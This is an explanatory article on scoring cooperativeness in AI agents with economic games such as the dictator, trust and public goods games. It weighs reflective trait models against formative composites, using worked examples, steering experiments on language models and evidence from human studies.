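# Reflective and formative measurement of cooperativeness in AI agents

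## Cooperation games and the scores built from them

A cooperation game is a short interaction with fixed rules and payoffs in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to help someone else, or decline to. Economists and psychologists built these games for human subjects, who usually play for real money. Researchers now give the same choices to AI agents, mostly large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text and answer in text), by describing the rules in a prompt and recording what the model chooses. One game covers only one kind of situation, so many studies run several, and the results can be combined into a single cooperativeness score. That score can be either an estimate of one lasting disposition behind the behaviour in every game, or a tally of behaviours that may have nothing in common except that someone considers them all important.

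### The six games

The simplest of these games is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives an endowment of e points and gives any amount g to a recipient who has no move, so the dictator ends with e − g and the recipient with g. Nothing forces the gift and the recipient cannot repay it, so researchers interpret it as generosity, meaning giving up something of one's own to benefit another agent. *Economic Games* (2021), a guide by Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues for researchers who use these games, reports that people give away about 30% of the endowment on average and that around a third of them give nothing. A gift of zero is harder to interpret because it can come from greed, a wish to come out ahead, or a wish to see the other player do badly. Thielmann and colleagues suggest adding a variant that pays the dictator a fixed sum whatever they give. A player who keeps everything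 in the ordinary game but gives the maximum in this variant was greedy, and probably not hostile.

In the trust game, both players start with e points. The trustor sends an amount g, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee sends back an amount r, which leaves the trustor with e − g + r and the trustee with e + 3g − r. The amount sent depends heavily on what the trustor expects to get back. The amount returned is a clearer sign of trustworthiness, since the trustee could keep everything. People send about half of what they have and return about 37% of the tripled sum, slightly more than the third needed to repay the trustor.

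In the public goods game, each member of a group chooses how much of an endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number larger than one but smaller than the number of players, then divides it equally among them. If there are four players and the pot is doubled, each point contributed returns two points to the group, of which the contributor gets half a point. Contributing therefore counts as a sign of willingness to give up points for the group, and holding back counts as free-riding.

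In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives double. Two cooperators end with 200 points each and two defectors with 100 each, while a lone defector ends with 300 and the partner with nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the partner does, so researchers interpret cooperation as concern for the partner or for the joint result. A player may defect out of greed, but also because they expect the partner to defect. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites meta-analyses in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot dilemmas and contributed 37.7% of their endowment in public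 goods games.

The ultimatum game is a dictator game with a veto. A proposer offers g out of e points. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps e − g and the responder gets g; if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers offer about 40%, well above what dictators give, presumably because they fear a refusal, so the offer reflects both generosity and caution. Responders almost always refuse offers below 10%. Such a refusal is costly punishment, because the responder gives up points to harm someone who has acted unfairly.

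In money-burning games, a player can harm another by paying to destroy their money, and gets nothing back. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, charged between 0.02 and 0.25 units for each unit destroyed, and 62.5% of their main sample burned something. But they had also given some players undeserved bonuses, and the burners mostly targeted the richest, so much of the burning looks like protest. The same applies to *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), in which each token spent removed five from the target. The targets had got their answers from a language model, and the design made it easy for players to see the earnings as undeserved.

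Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove such motives by giving players equal expected endowments and no wrong to avenge. Players still destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions when the victim could see it and in 39.4% when random losses could hide it. Destruction was free in that game, however, whereas spite in the strict sense means accepting a loss to harm another agent, with no later gain and no wrong to punish. Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review later experiments and conclude that players still destroy money when they have to pay to do so. Some of this destruction comes from fear, because players who expect an attack often attack too. When only one side can destroy money, which removes that fear, the rates they report range from almost zero to about 15%.

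Hardly any of these games isolates a single motive. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tests 18 recent AI models on a set of economic games. It lists altruism as the only motive for the dictator game, but lists trust, fairness, altruism and reciprocity for the trust game.

### From play to indicators

An indicator is one measured behaviour that enters a score. Researchers usually code behaviour in each game from 0 to 1 so that different games can be compared. They code amounts as shares, so giving 40 points out of 100 scores .40, and yes-or-no choices as rates. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard rule for rates, which divides cooperative decisions by all decisions. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times per model and coded both amounts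 and choices this way. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored .496 for dictator giving, .95 in the prisoner's dilemma and .96 in the public goods game.

Each indicator describes a game under particular conditions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports that people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed. The rules of the game also set an indicator's endpoints, but they don't determine how much is good. A dictator who gives .50 splits evenly, while one who gives .90 keeps only .10. Coding the .90 as more cooperative depends on a judgment, though a defensible one, that more giving is always better.

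Costly harm to partners who did nothing wrong needs reverse-coding, so that a higher number is better on every indicator. Restraint is one minus the rate of this harm, so an agent that pays to destroy such a partner's points in 80% of its chances has a restraint of .20. Before reversing the scale, the scorer has to separate this harm from punishment. Li and Shirado treat paying to punish a partner who refused to cooperate as a contribution to maintaining the norm, so in their coding more of it is better.

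In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) made an early attempt to evaluate cooperativeness in language models, and many of their difficulties came before they coded any responses. They wanted stories about people, companies and countries instead of bare point tables, so they had paid workers and a GPT-3 model write scenarios with the payoffs of a dictator game, an ultimatum game, a prisoner's dilemma, or a choice of punishment for someone who had broken an agreement. They rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that people wrote, many of which were actually other games. A spot check of the model-written dilemmas that hired reviewers had passed found a false-positive rate of 85%. If a story has the wrong payoffs, an indicator coded from it does not measure what it was meant to, even if the score is calculated correctly.

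On the 786 scenarios that Chan and colleagues kept, larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions leaned towards equal splits, proportionate punishment and cooperation. Telling the models whether an interaction would be repeated made no significant difference, although it should matter a great deal to a strategic player. Chan and colleagues also asked one model for advice in 36 dialogues, nine for each game, and classed 29 of the 36 first answers as cooperative. This count is a small cooperativeness score that weights the four games equally and treats lenient punishment as cooperative, even though, as they point out, leniency may fail to deter harm.

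### Four invented agents

The arithmetic is easier to see with made-up agents. Each has four indicators, and the last column is their plain average.

| Agent | Giving | Public goods contribution | Trust-game return | Restraint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .90 | .90 | .80 | .20 | .70 |
| B | .70 | .70 | .70 | .70 | .70 |
| C | .60 | .50 | .60 | .95 | .66 |
| D | .30 | .30 | .30 | 1.00 | .48 |

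A and B both total 2.80 across their four numbers, but A pays to harm a blameless partner 80% of the time it has the chance, and B 30%. A makes up the difference by being the most generous agent in the table.

Jeon and Mago cite a field experiment in Namibia in which 16% of the people who destroyed another's income had also made above-median contributions to a public good, so the combination does occur. It seems to be less common than it would be by chance, since the share would be closer to half if destroyers contributed like everyone else.

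A correlation measures how closely two indicators rise and fall together across agents. It ranges from −1 (a perfect downward straight line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect upward straight line). To compute it, we multiply each agent's differences from the mean on the two indicators and add up the products. We then divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. For giving and public goods contribution in the table, this comes to .19 / √(.1875 × .20), or about .98. For giving and restraint it is about −.88, so the more generous agents in the table tend to be more harmful. Four agents are far too few to establish a relationship, but strong correlations also appear among real models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the models that spent more on punishment tended to be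 those whose public goods contributions fell further, with a rank correlation of −.84 across eleven models. Other pairs of behaviours look unrelated. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* reports that a model that cooperates 70% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma does not demand less in bargaining.

Standardising puts indicators with different spreads on the same scale. The scorer subtracts the group's mean from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from that mean. Giving in the table has a mean of .625 and a standard deviation of .25, so A's .90 becomes 1.1, or 1.1 standard deviations above average. A's restraint becomes −1.4. Standardising does not change correlations, but a standardised value describes an agent's place in a group. Mean restraint here is about .71, so an agent that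 harmed blameless partners in 29% of its chances would get a standardised restraint of roughly zero. That score looks unremarkable, but it shows only that the agent was about average for its group.

### What people want from a total

What a total needs to provide depends on how it is used. A researcher who only wants to describe agents briefly needs a fair summary of the games played. Someone who expects a high scorer to behave well in an untested negotiation also needs a reason to think that play in the games carries over. A company choosing between agents has to accept the exchange rate built into the total, and a plain average would give it no reason to prefer B to A. A regulator or buyer might instead set a minimum score. A minimum of .65 would admit A and exclude D, which gives little but has never paid to hurt anyone.

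Whether any of these uses is sound depends on what the .70 stands for. It may estimate a trait, a lasting disposition that nobody observes directly and that causes behaviour in many situations. If so, A and B have about the same amount of cooperativeness, and each game measures it with some noise. A's restraint score of .20 would be a chance result, as when a good student fails one exam, and the .70 should help predict how A will behave in a fifth game. Measurement specialists call this a reflective model because the indicators reflect the trait.

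On the other reading, the formative model, the .70 is only a weighted summary of the four behaviours, and A and B tie when all four count equally. Generosity and restraint need not share a cause, so A's .20 needs no special explanation. The tie depends on the equal weights, and someone who minded harm more than stinginess could reasonably have chosen different ones. The .70 by itself gives no reason to expect any particular behaviour in the fifth game.

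## Choosing between a trait model and a weighted summary

Agent A's score of .70 can be read as an estimate of a trait or as a sum of four behaviours. The two readings rest on different equations, and each equation requires assumptions about what causes what. Researchers can test some of these assumptions by altering an AI agent in ways they could never alter a person.

### Three equations

A reflective model has one equation for each indicator:

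xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the agent's value on indicator i, such as its giving in the dictator game, measured from the group average. The agent's level of the trait is η (eta), and the loading λᵢ (lambda) is how much the indicator rises when the trait rises by one unit. The term εᵢ (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the indicator. The indicators should vary together because the same η appears in the equation for every game. With standardised values and uncorrelated ε terms, the correlation between two indicators equals the product of their loadings, so loadings of .8 and .6 imply a correlation of .48.

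*The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) points out that the ε term combines random error with causes that are specific to one indicator. Suppose agent A gets another thousand chances to burn a blameless partner's money and again takes 80% of them. Random error no longer explains its restraint of .20, and anyone who keeps the trait model has to say that A has a lasting quirk that appears only in money-burning games. The equation permits this, but the trait isn't much use for predicting A's conduct if a quirk accounts for so much of it.

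Formative models come in two forms. In a causal-formative model, the indicators cause the unobserved variable:

η = Σγᵢxᵢ + ζ

The sign Σ means "add up over all the indicators". Each γᵢ (gamma) is the causal effect of indicator i on η when the other indicators stay the same, and ζ (zeta) stands for every cause of η that is missing from the list. A composite has neither an unobserved variable nor a leftover term:

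C = Σwᵢxᵢ

C is the total and wᵢ is the nominal weight on indicator i. With four weights of .25, agent A's total is .225 + .225 + .20 + .05, or .70.

The two formative equations look almost alike, and many researchers use "formative" for both. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) attributes much of the confusion in this field to that habit. A γ is a causal effect, so an estimate of it can be wrong, whereas a w is only a weight, which the scorer may choose in advance or tune to predict something. Causal indicators also have to belong to the concept that η represents, but a composite can combine almost anything. Bollen and Bauldry give the example of a composite of age, sex and race, which an analyst might build just to compare their joint influence with that of education.

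Reputation is a plausible causal-formative variable for agents that play in public. If other agents watch A give generously and burn money, both behaviours change how much they trust it. Rumours and the name of A's developer also affect that trust, and would go into ζ. The average in the table of four agents has no ζ, because A's .70 is calculated entirely from its four values.

### Four questions for a set of games

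Researchers usually choose between these equations before looking at any data, by considering a few questions, including which way causation runs. Bollen and Bauldry recommend imagining a change in η and considering whether every indicator should change too, then imagining a change in one indicator and considering whether η should change. They try this on five survey questions about health that 483 Americans answered. If people come to feel healthier, they should rate their health higher and be more satisfied with it, so both answers fit a reflective model. A hospital stay can easily make someone feel less healthy, but feeling healthier doesn't change whether they were in the hospital last year. The hospital questions, and one about seeing a doctor, therefore fit better as causes.

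In cooperation games, a general disposition to benefit partners could plausibly raise giving, contributions and returns together. It's much harder to see how these behaviours could create the disposition, because a language model that keeps nothing from one game to the next can't become more cooperative by giving 90 points to a stranger. Unless the agent has a memory or goes through further training, a causal-formative model can only describe something outside it, such as its reputation, so the realistic choice for the agent itself is between a trait model and a composite.

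Another question is whether one game could replace another. Under a trait model, indicators with similar loadings are interchangeable. Dictator giving and public goods contributions are nearly interchangeable, since in both an agent gives up points for others, although a contributor gets some of them back. Trust-game returns are less so because they also repay a favour. Restraint is not interchangeable with any of these, since no number of giving games would show whether an agent burns money. If we replaced A's restraint with a second dictator game in which it again gave .90, its average would rise from .70 to .875.

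The indicators in a trait model must also correlate. If all the loadings are positive, all the correlations should be positive too, whereas a composite requires no particular pattern. Giving and restraint correlate at −.88 among the four invented agents. A single trait could produce that correlation only if restraint had a negative loading. A high scorer would then be an agent that spends freely to raise or lower other players' payoffs. Such a trait might exist, but few people would call it cooperativeness.

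However, correlations between indicators are weaker evidence than they look. Edwards warns that low correlations may only mean that the reflective measures are badly designed, and that formative indicators can coincidentally show the pattern a trait model predicts. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, adds that indicators can correlate because they share a method or a wording. This is a risk with language models, since an evaluator may well use one prompt template for every game. A statistical test for a single factor can therefore count against a trait model but can't establish one.

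When an indicator drops out, a trait estimate becomes less precise but still estimates the same trait, whereas a composite becomes a different quantity. Without restraint, the averages are .87 for A, .70 for B, .57 for C and .30 for D. With restraint but without giving, they are .70 for B, .68 for C, .63 for A and .53 for D, so A falls from first to third. Someone who believed in the trait would have to attribute this change in rank to noise.

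Given these answers, a trait model is defensible for giving and contributions, and perhaps for returns. If the score also includes restraint, a weighted summary describes it better, unless experiments show that one cause drives all four.

### The intervention test

Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, argue that only manipulation can show which way causation runs. They describe an earlier study that scored 490 people on parole using nine yes-or-no items, such as having a high school diploma and having no history of opiate use. The items fitted a standard model for test questions reasonably well overall, so the researchers interpreted them as measuring a hidden ability to complete parole. But a diploma is obviously not a symptom of that ability, so the good fit did not show which way causation ran.

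Developers can directly change a language model's cooperativeness by retraining it or altering its internal activity while it answers, which nobody can do with a person. Suppose the loadings are .8 for giving, .6 for contributions, .6 for returns and .4 for restraint, with all values standardised. If training raises dictator giving alone, the change belongs in that game's ε, and under a trait model the other games should not change. The agent's score would rise without any change in the trait, as happens when a teacher drills a class on one exam question. If training instead raises the trait by half a standard deviation, giving should rise by .40 standard deviations, contributions and returns by .30 each, and restraint by .20. A composite makes no prediction about the other games and implies only that a rise of .20 in giving adds .05 to an equally weighted total.

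If two quite different interventions both work through one trait, both should change scores on the four games in the same ratio, here 4 to 3 to 3 to 2. Matching ratios are stronger evidence of a common trait than a change in all four scores, because training might happen to affect four separate causes at once. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) develops formal tests that can reject a causal reading of a factor.

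Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this one so far, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024, two dictator-game prompts that differed in a single word, calling the decision maker either "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49.1% of the money under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one, and 46.4% when the prompt had neither word, so most of the difference came from "selfish".

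They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which have a recognisable meaning. They selected the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the two prompts, about 0.024% of the total. To test whether these features caused the giving, they kept the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the features most active in step-by-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing a size-matched random set of other candidate features cut it by 0.6 points.

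For the other games, Zhang and colleagues combined 655 of the features into a single direction and pushed Llama's internal activity along it, with no persona in the prompt. Pushing in the generous direction raised public goods contributions, ultimatum offers and the amount sent in the trust game, and pushing the other way lowered them. The average amount sent in the trust game rose from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2% with the generous push and fell to 2.8% with the selfish one. The same pushes barely changed Llama's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so they weren't simply raising or lowering every number.

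This is good evidence that several kinds of giving share an internal cause in Llama, but the cause may not be generosity. Pushing Llama towards generosity also raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder in the ultimatum game. Generosity alone would give a responder no reason to reject more offers, since a refusal leaves both players with nothing. A tendency towards equal splits explains this better. It also fits the findings that stronger pushes moved dictator gifts towards half and that some of the features promoted words such as "split" and "equal". The puzzles are also an imperfect control, because they have a correct answer, while a gift can be any number from 0 to 100. Zhang and colleagues did steer choices about saving and gambling, which have no recipient, but they ran these as tests of preferences that might be related to altruism.

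This result also doesn't carry over directly to a cooperativeness score, because the experiment varies the state of one model, whereas a score compares different models. Llama could use one mechanism in every giving game even if the differences between Llama and other models came from several unrelated quirks of training. Zhang and colleagues also didn't check whether behavior changed in fixed proportions across the games. Nor did they include a game in which Llama could pay to hurt a blameless partner, so their result can't show whether restraint belongs with the other three indicators.

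Other interventions have given less consistent results. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also applies one internal direction unchanged to several games. In the prisoner's dilemma, stronger pushes along it went with more cooperation (a correlation of .93). In the stag hunt, where two players do best if both hunt stag but either can safely hunt hare alone, the same pushes made the model choose stag less often (−.82). If the direction were a cooperativeness trait, its loadings would have opposite signs in two games where cooperation benefits both players. Moderate pushes had no steady effect in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different places.

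Training can also have uneven effects. *Social Priors* (2026) compares language models trained to be prosocial or antisocial with the original models. When the partner had no track record, the prosocial versions sent more in the trust game than the antisocial ones, as a trait model would predict. But the antisocial versions also sent more than the originals, even though they scored lower on a trust questionnaire. After ten friendly exchanges, the antisocial versions sent $7.3 to an ordinary person and $3.7 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant, while the prosocial versions sent about $8.6 to both. The training seems to have changed how the models treat particular partners as well as how willing they are to send money in general.

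Together, these experiments make it plausible that giving has a shared cause in at least one model, but they don't support a single trait behind every kind of cooperation.

### Why a causal-formative variable needs outcomes

Suppose a scorer wants to estimate how much giving and restraint each contribute to an agent's reputation, and has data on both indicators for hundreds of agents but no measure of reputation. Any pair of weights will produce some variable, and the data can't show that it's the wrong one. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can*, point out that even with complete data on a whole population, there would be infinitely many ways to combine the indicators. A reflective model avoids this problem because a common cause produces observable correlations among its effects.

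The way out is to measure something that reputation affects. Let y₁ be the number of points that other agents entrust to this one, and set the scale so that y₁ = η + ε₁. Substituting the causal-formative equation for η gives

y₁ = Σγᵢxᵢ + (ζ + ε₁)

This is an ordinary regression of points entrusted on the indicators, and it estimates each γ. But ζ and ε₁ appear only as a sum, so the scorer can't tell how much of the leftover variation comes from unlisted causes of reputation and how much from noise in the points.

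A second outcome solves this. Let y₂ be how often other agents choose this one as a partner, with y₂ = λ₂η + ε₂. If neither outcome affects the other and their error terms are unrelated, the scorer can now estimate every quantity in the model. The data can also contradict the model. Franke, Preacher and Rigdon (2008), in *Proportional structural effects of formative indicators*, show that under this model the indicators must affect the two outcomes in the same proportion, because all their influence passes through η. If reputation affects partner choice twice as strongly as it affects points entrusted, giving and restraint must too. If restraint instead strongly affected partner choice but hardly changed the points, while giving did the reverse, a single reputation could not explain both effects.

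In Bollen and Bauldry's health data, a model that treated all five answers as effects of perceived health fitted badly. A model that treated the three doctor and hospital questions as causes and the two ratings as effects fitted well. The variance of ζ, the part of perceived health that the causes don't explain, was clearly above zero, which ruled out the version in which perceived health is exactly a weighted sum of the three causes.

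### The dispute over formative measurement

Critics of formative measurement also object mainly to its need for outcomes. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007), in *Reconsidering Formative Measurement*, argue that it leaves a measure open to interpretational confounding, in which a variable ends up meaning something other than what the researcher intended. The researcher names the variable after its indicators, but the estimated weights depend on the outcomes. In an example from Franke and colleagues, beer, wine and spirits can add up to alcohol consumption if the outcomes are signs of drunkenness, but to liquid or calorie intake if the outcomes are signs of being full. Howell and colleagues conclude that researchers should use reflective measures whenever they can.

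Edwards goes further and recommends abandoning formative models altogether. He argues that a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a part isn't distinct from its whole. If cooperativeness consists of giving and restraint, giving doesn't cause it any more than a wheel causes a car. He also compares a formative total to a survey question that asks for one rating of three qualities. Any trained survey designer would split that question, so it makes little sense to collect three ratings and then merge them. Formative models also treat the indicators as free of error, but every record of behaviour contains some.

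Bollen (2007), in *Interpretational Confounding Is Due to Misspecification, Not to Type of Indicator*, replied that the trouble comes from incorrect models. If giving causes reputation, its effect on reputation should be the same whichever outcome the researcher uses, and a change would show that the model has left something out or misplaced a causal link. Howell, Breivik and Wilcox, in *Is Formative Measurement Really Measurement?*, answered that researchers usually can't detect such mistakes in practice. Bollen and Bauldry later suggested that the two sides had been describing different things. Composite weights can change with the outcome even when nothing is wrong, but a change in causal coefficients is a warning that the model may be incorrect.

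*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) responds to seven common criticisms, including those about confounding, measurement error and multiple dimensions. It argues that critics often fail to distinguish causal-formative indicators from composites, and that they present problems common to all indicators as if only formative ones had them. Edwards's part–whole argument seems to make the first mistake. It is sound for a composite, but it doesn't apply to reputation, which exists in other agents' expectations and is not part of the behaviour that shaped it.

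Bollen and Diamantopoulos acknowledge in their subtitle that they hold a minority view. Rhemtulla and colleagues agree that many indicators are causes, but object to calling the use of such indicators measurement. They argue that once a researcher has enough good effect indicators to identify a variable, causal indicators add nothing to its identification, though their effects may be interesting in their own right. *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference* criticizes both reflective and formative models because they typically assume one dimension, while the causally relevant phenomena underlying a score usually have several.

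Someone who builds a cooperativeness score can avoid most of this dispute by fixing the weights in advance. Rhemtulla and colleagues note that such a composite isn't open to interpretational confounding, because no outcome influences its weights. But nobody can then say that the games "measure" the total.

Two of Edwards's complaints still apply to such a composite. If an evaluator gave agent A only 25 chances to burn money, its restraint of .20 would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about .08. A quarter of that error would carry over into the total, even though the formula has no error term. More seriously, the total is ambiguous, because a reader who sees only the totals can't tell A from B.

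### Reporting a profile with no total

When a variable is nothing more than a combination of its parts, Edwards suggests dropping the variable and studying the parts jointly. For cooperation games, this means publishing a profile with a value for each indicator and no total.

The best case for a profile comes from a list of 27 agent properties that grew out of a 2025 workshop on cooperative AI. These properties should help predict how agents behave when their interests partly conflict. The list has separate entries for altruism, a preference for seeing others do badly (which includes spite), keeping commitments, understanding other agents, helping to enforce norms, using threats, and being easy to exploit. A's generosity can't make up for its money burning on such a list, because the two aren't added together.

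The list also doesn't classify properties as desirable or undesirable, since that depends on an agent's other properties and where it is deployed. An agent that gives 90% to anyone who asks may be a good partner among friendly agents but an easy victim among hostile ones. A composite can't easily reflect this because it has to count more giving as either better or worse for every agent and every use.

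Testing one property at a time can also help an evaluator distinguish cooperativeness from poor strategic reasoning. Many language models aren't reliably strategic, so an agent may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only because it hasn't worked out that defecting has a higher payoff. A total score counts this as cooperativeness. An evaluator who measures altruism and strategic competence separately, with several different tasks for each, has a better chance of noticing the mistake. The evaluator can then predict which properties lead to good outcomes between agents and check those predictions in simulated games.

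A profile may fail to rank the agents. In the table of four agents, no agent does at least as well as another on all four indicators, so the profiles alone don't show which of any two is better overall. A company that has to choose one agent will still weigh generosity against restraint, perhaps without writing the weights down. A list of properties can also leave out something important, and 27 separate results are a lot for a buyer to read.

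Trait models still have a role in a profile, since each entry needs a measure. Edwards's preferred design, which uses several reflective indicators for each dimension, would suit cooperation games well. An evaluator could estimate generosity from several giving games and restraint from several money-burning games with different costs and victims, then use interventions to check whether scores within each group change together. Agent A would get one high estimate and one low one, and anyone who still wanted a total would have to state how much generosity offsets a given amount of harm.

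## Testing for a common trait, with the evidence from people

If one trait drives behaviour in several games, the results of those games should correlate in a particular pattern, and data can contradict that pattern. Most of the evidence comes from people, because psychologists and economists have studied for decades whether someone who shares money in one game also shares it in the next. Their tests range from examining the correlations to checking whether the estimated trait predicts anything outside the games, and data can pass the early tests but fail a later one.

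### The correlation matrix

A correlation matrix lists the correlation between every pair of indicators. Four indicators give six correlations, all of which should be positive if a single trait raises all four. A correlation near zero is evidence against a common trait unless the trait barely affects one of the two indicators.

The usual starting point is *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*, by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014). Over 1,400 people took part online, and 576 of them played one round each of the dictator game, the public goods game and both roles of the trust game. The mean correlation among these four decisions was .407. Peysakhovich and colleagues concluded that people have a general and stable inclination to give something up to benefit others, which they called the cooperative phenotype. They also accepted that decisions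 in some of the games depend on other things, such as what a player expects from strangers.

Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for the same pattern among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Each correlation includes far fewer people, because most participants played only some of the games. In Norway, dictator giving correlated at .22 with public goods contributions among the 605 people who played both. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma correlated at .13 with contributions and at only .05 with giving, and the latter could easily be chance. The correlation between giving and contributing ranged from .12 in a Swedish sample to .31 in an American one.

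These correlations are much weaker than .407, but part of the gap may be noise. Random error in either indicator pulls a correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

An indicator's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error, and it can be estimated by correlating two repeats of the same game. If two indicators each have a reliability of .65, a true correlation of .60 between them appears as .39. The Norwegian participants made one decision in each game, and they played the prisoner's dilemma about four months after the first dictator game.

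Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Econographics*, dealt with this problem by measuring many behaviours twice and using the repeats to correct for error. They measured 21 economic behaviours, including sharing, patience, overconfidence and attitudes to risk, in a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. After the correction, giving in a dictator game correlated at .60 with the amount sent in a trust game. Both giving and sending correlated at between .34 and .49 with two measures of how much people returned in the trust game.

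A matrix like this makes it very likely that the behaviours are related. But the games have many features in common besides a chance to cooperate. Players usually receive money they did not earn, deal with an anonymous stranger and don't expect to meet them again. People who take such situations seriously might share more in all of them without being any more cooperative elsewhere.

### Cooperation and punishment

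The clearest pattern in the correlations is that punishing others is separate from giving. Peysakhovich and colleagues also had people play games in which they could pay to punish others. They then ran an exploratory factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying dimensions that can reproduce the correlations. The cooperation decisions loaded on one factor and the punishment decisions on another.

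Chapman and colleagues found the same split with a different design. Participants saw a trust game in which the sender had sent everything and the receiver had returned nothing. They could then pay to reduce either player's points. About two thirds punished the receiver. About a third punished the sender, who had done nothing wrong, and almost all of them also punished the receiver. Punishing the receiver and punishing the sender correlated at .43, but neither correlated above .08 with any of the four measures of giving, sending and returning.

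Reigstad and colleagues report correlations of .04 to .05 between punishment and three cooperation measures. This evidence is weaker because punishing cost nothing in their game and the samples ranged from 95 to 241 people. But *Prosociality in the economic Dictator Game is associated with less parochialism* (Mosleh, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) cites five studies in which people who paid more to help others were not typically more willing to pay to punish selfishness.

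Children may differ. *Stable intuition and the rise of deliberative prosociality in childhood* ran a factor analysis of 19 decisions and found that accepting low ultimatum offers fell on the same factor as giving and contributing. The more generous children therefore tended to reject fewer unfair offers, which makes costly punishment a negative indicator of the trait. Punishment does not behave like another measure of generosity in either case. A scorer may still want to count it as cooperative, as Li and Shirado do, but the data from people do not support treating it as an effect of the same trait.

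### One factor, and why alpha can't test for it

A one-factor model expresses the trait hypothesis as a prediction that the correlation between any two indicators equals the product of their loadings. Software finds the loadings that best fit the observed correlations, then measures the remaining mismatch. Three indicators have three correlations and three loadings, so the software can almost always match the correlations exactly, and the fit doesn't test the hypothesis. Four indicators have six correlations but only four loadings, which leaves two degrees of freedom for testing the model.

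McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, gave the one-factor model a much harder test. They had 276 people, mostly students in Miami, make six dictator decisions, six decisions about how much to send in the trust game and six about how much to return. They varied the stakes so that people would not simply repeat one answer. A common measure of misfit is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), for which values below about .06 usually count as good and values above .10 as poor. The RMSEA was .163 for the one-factor model and .034 for a model with a separate factor for each kind of decision.

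The one-factor model failed because the six rounds of each game resemble each other more than they resemble rounds of the other games. The 18 decisions therefore cannot be treated as interchangeable measures of one trait, but a common trait could still influence all three behaviours, since the three factors correlated at .53 to .63. Squaring these correlations shows that any two of the behaviours share 28% to 40% of their variation once random error is removed.

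Researchers often report a simpler statistic called alpha, which estimates how reliable a total is. For k standardised indicators with a mean correlation of r̄, it equals

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The four decisions that Peysakhovich and colleagues studied have an average correlation of .407, so their standardized alpha is 4 × .407 / (1 + 3 × .407), or about .73. Many researchers regard anything above .70 as acceptable, but an alpha this high does not show that the four decisions measure one trait.

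Alpha reflects the correlations only through their mean, though, and very different patterns can have the same mean. Suppose giving and contributing correlate at .90, as do sending and returning, but every correlation between the two pairs is .16. The mean is again .407 and alpha is again .73, although the games now seem to measure two nearly separate things. Alpha also rises with the number of indicators, so eight games with the same mean correlation would have an alpha of .85. The 18 decisions in the Miami study had a mean correlation of .51, which gives an alpha of .95, even though one factor fitted those data badly.

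### The tetrad test

Unlike alpha, the tetrad test checks the pattern of correlations among indicators. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, developed the idea in the early twentieth century to argue for a general factor in intelligence. The test uses four indicators at a time and does not require estimating the loadings first.

Suppose a trait has loadings of .8 on dictator giving, .7 on public goods contributions, .6 on trust-game returns and .5 on prisoner's dilemma cooperation. If nothing else links the games, giving and contributions correlate at .8 × .7, or .56. There are three ways to split four indicators into two pairs:

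| Pairs | Correlations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Giving with contributions; returns with prisoner's dilemma | .56 × .30 | .168 |
| Giving with returns; contributions with prisoner's dilemma | .48 × .35 | .168 |
| Giving with prisoner's dilemma; contributions with returns | .40 × .42 | .168 |

The products are equal because each one contains all four loadings once, and .8 × .7 × .6 × .5 is .168 in any order. Other loadings would give a different number, but the three products would still be equal. In a real sample they are never exactly equal, so the researcher has to check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce.

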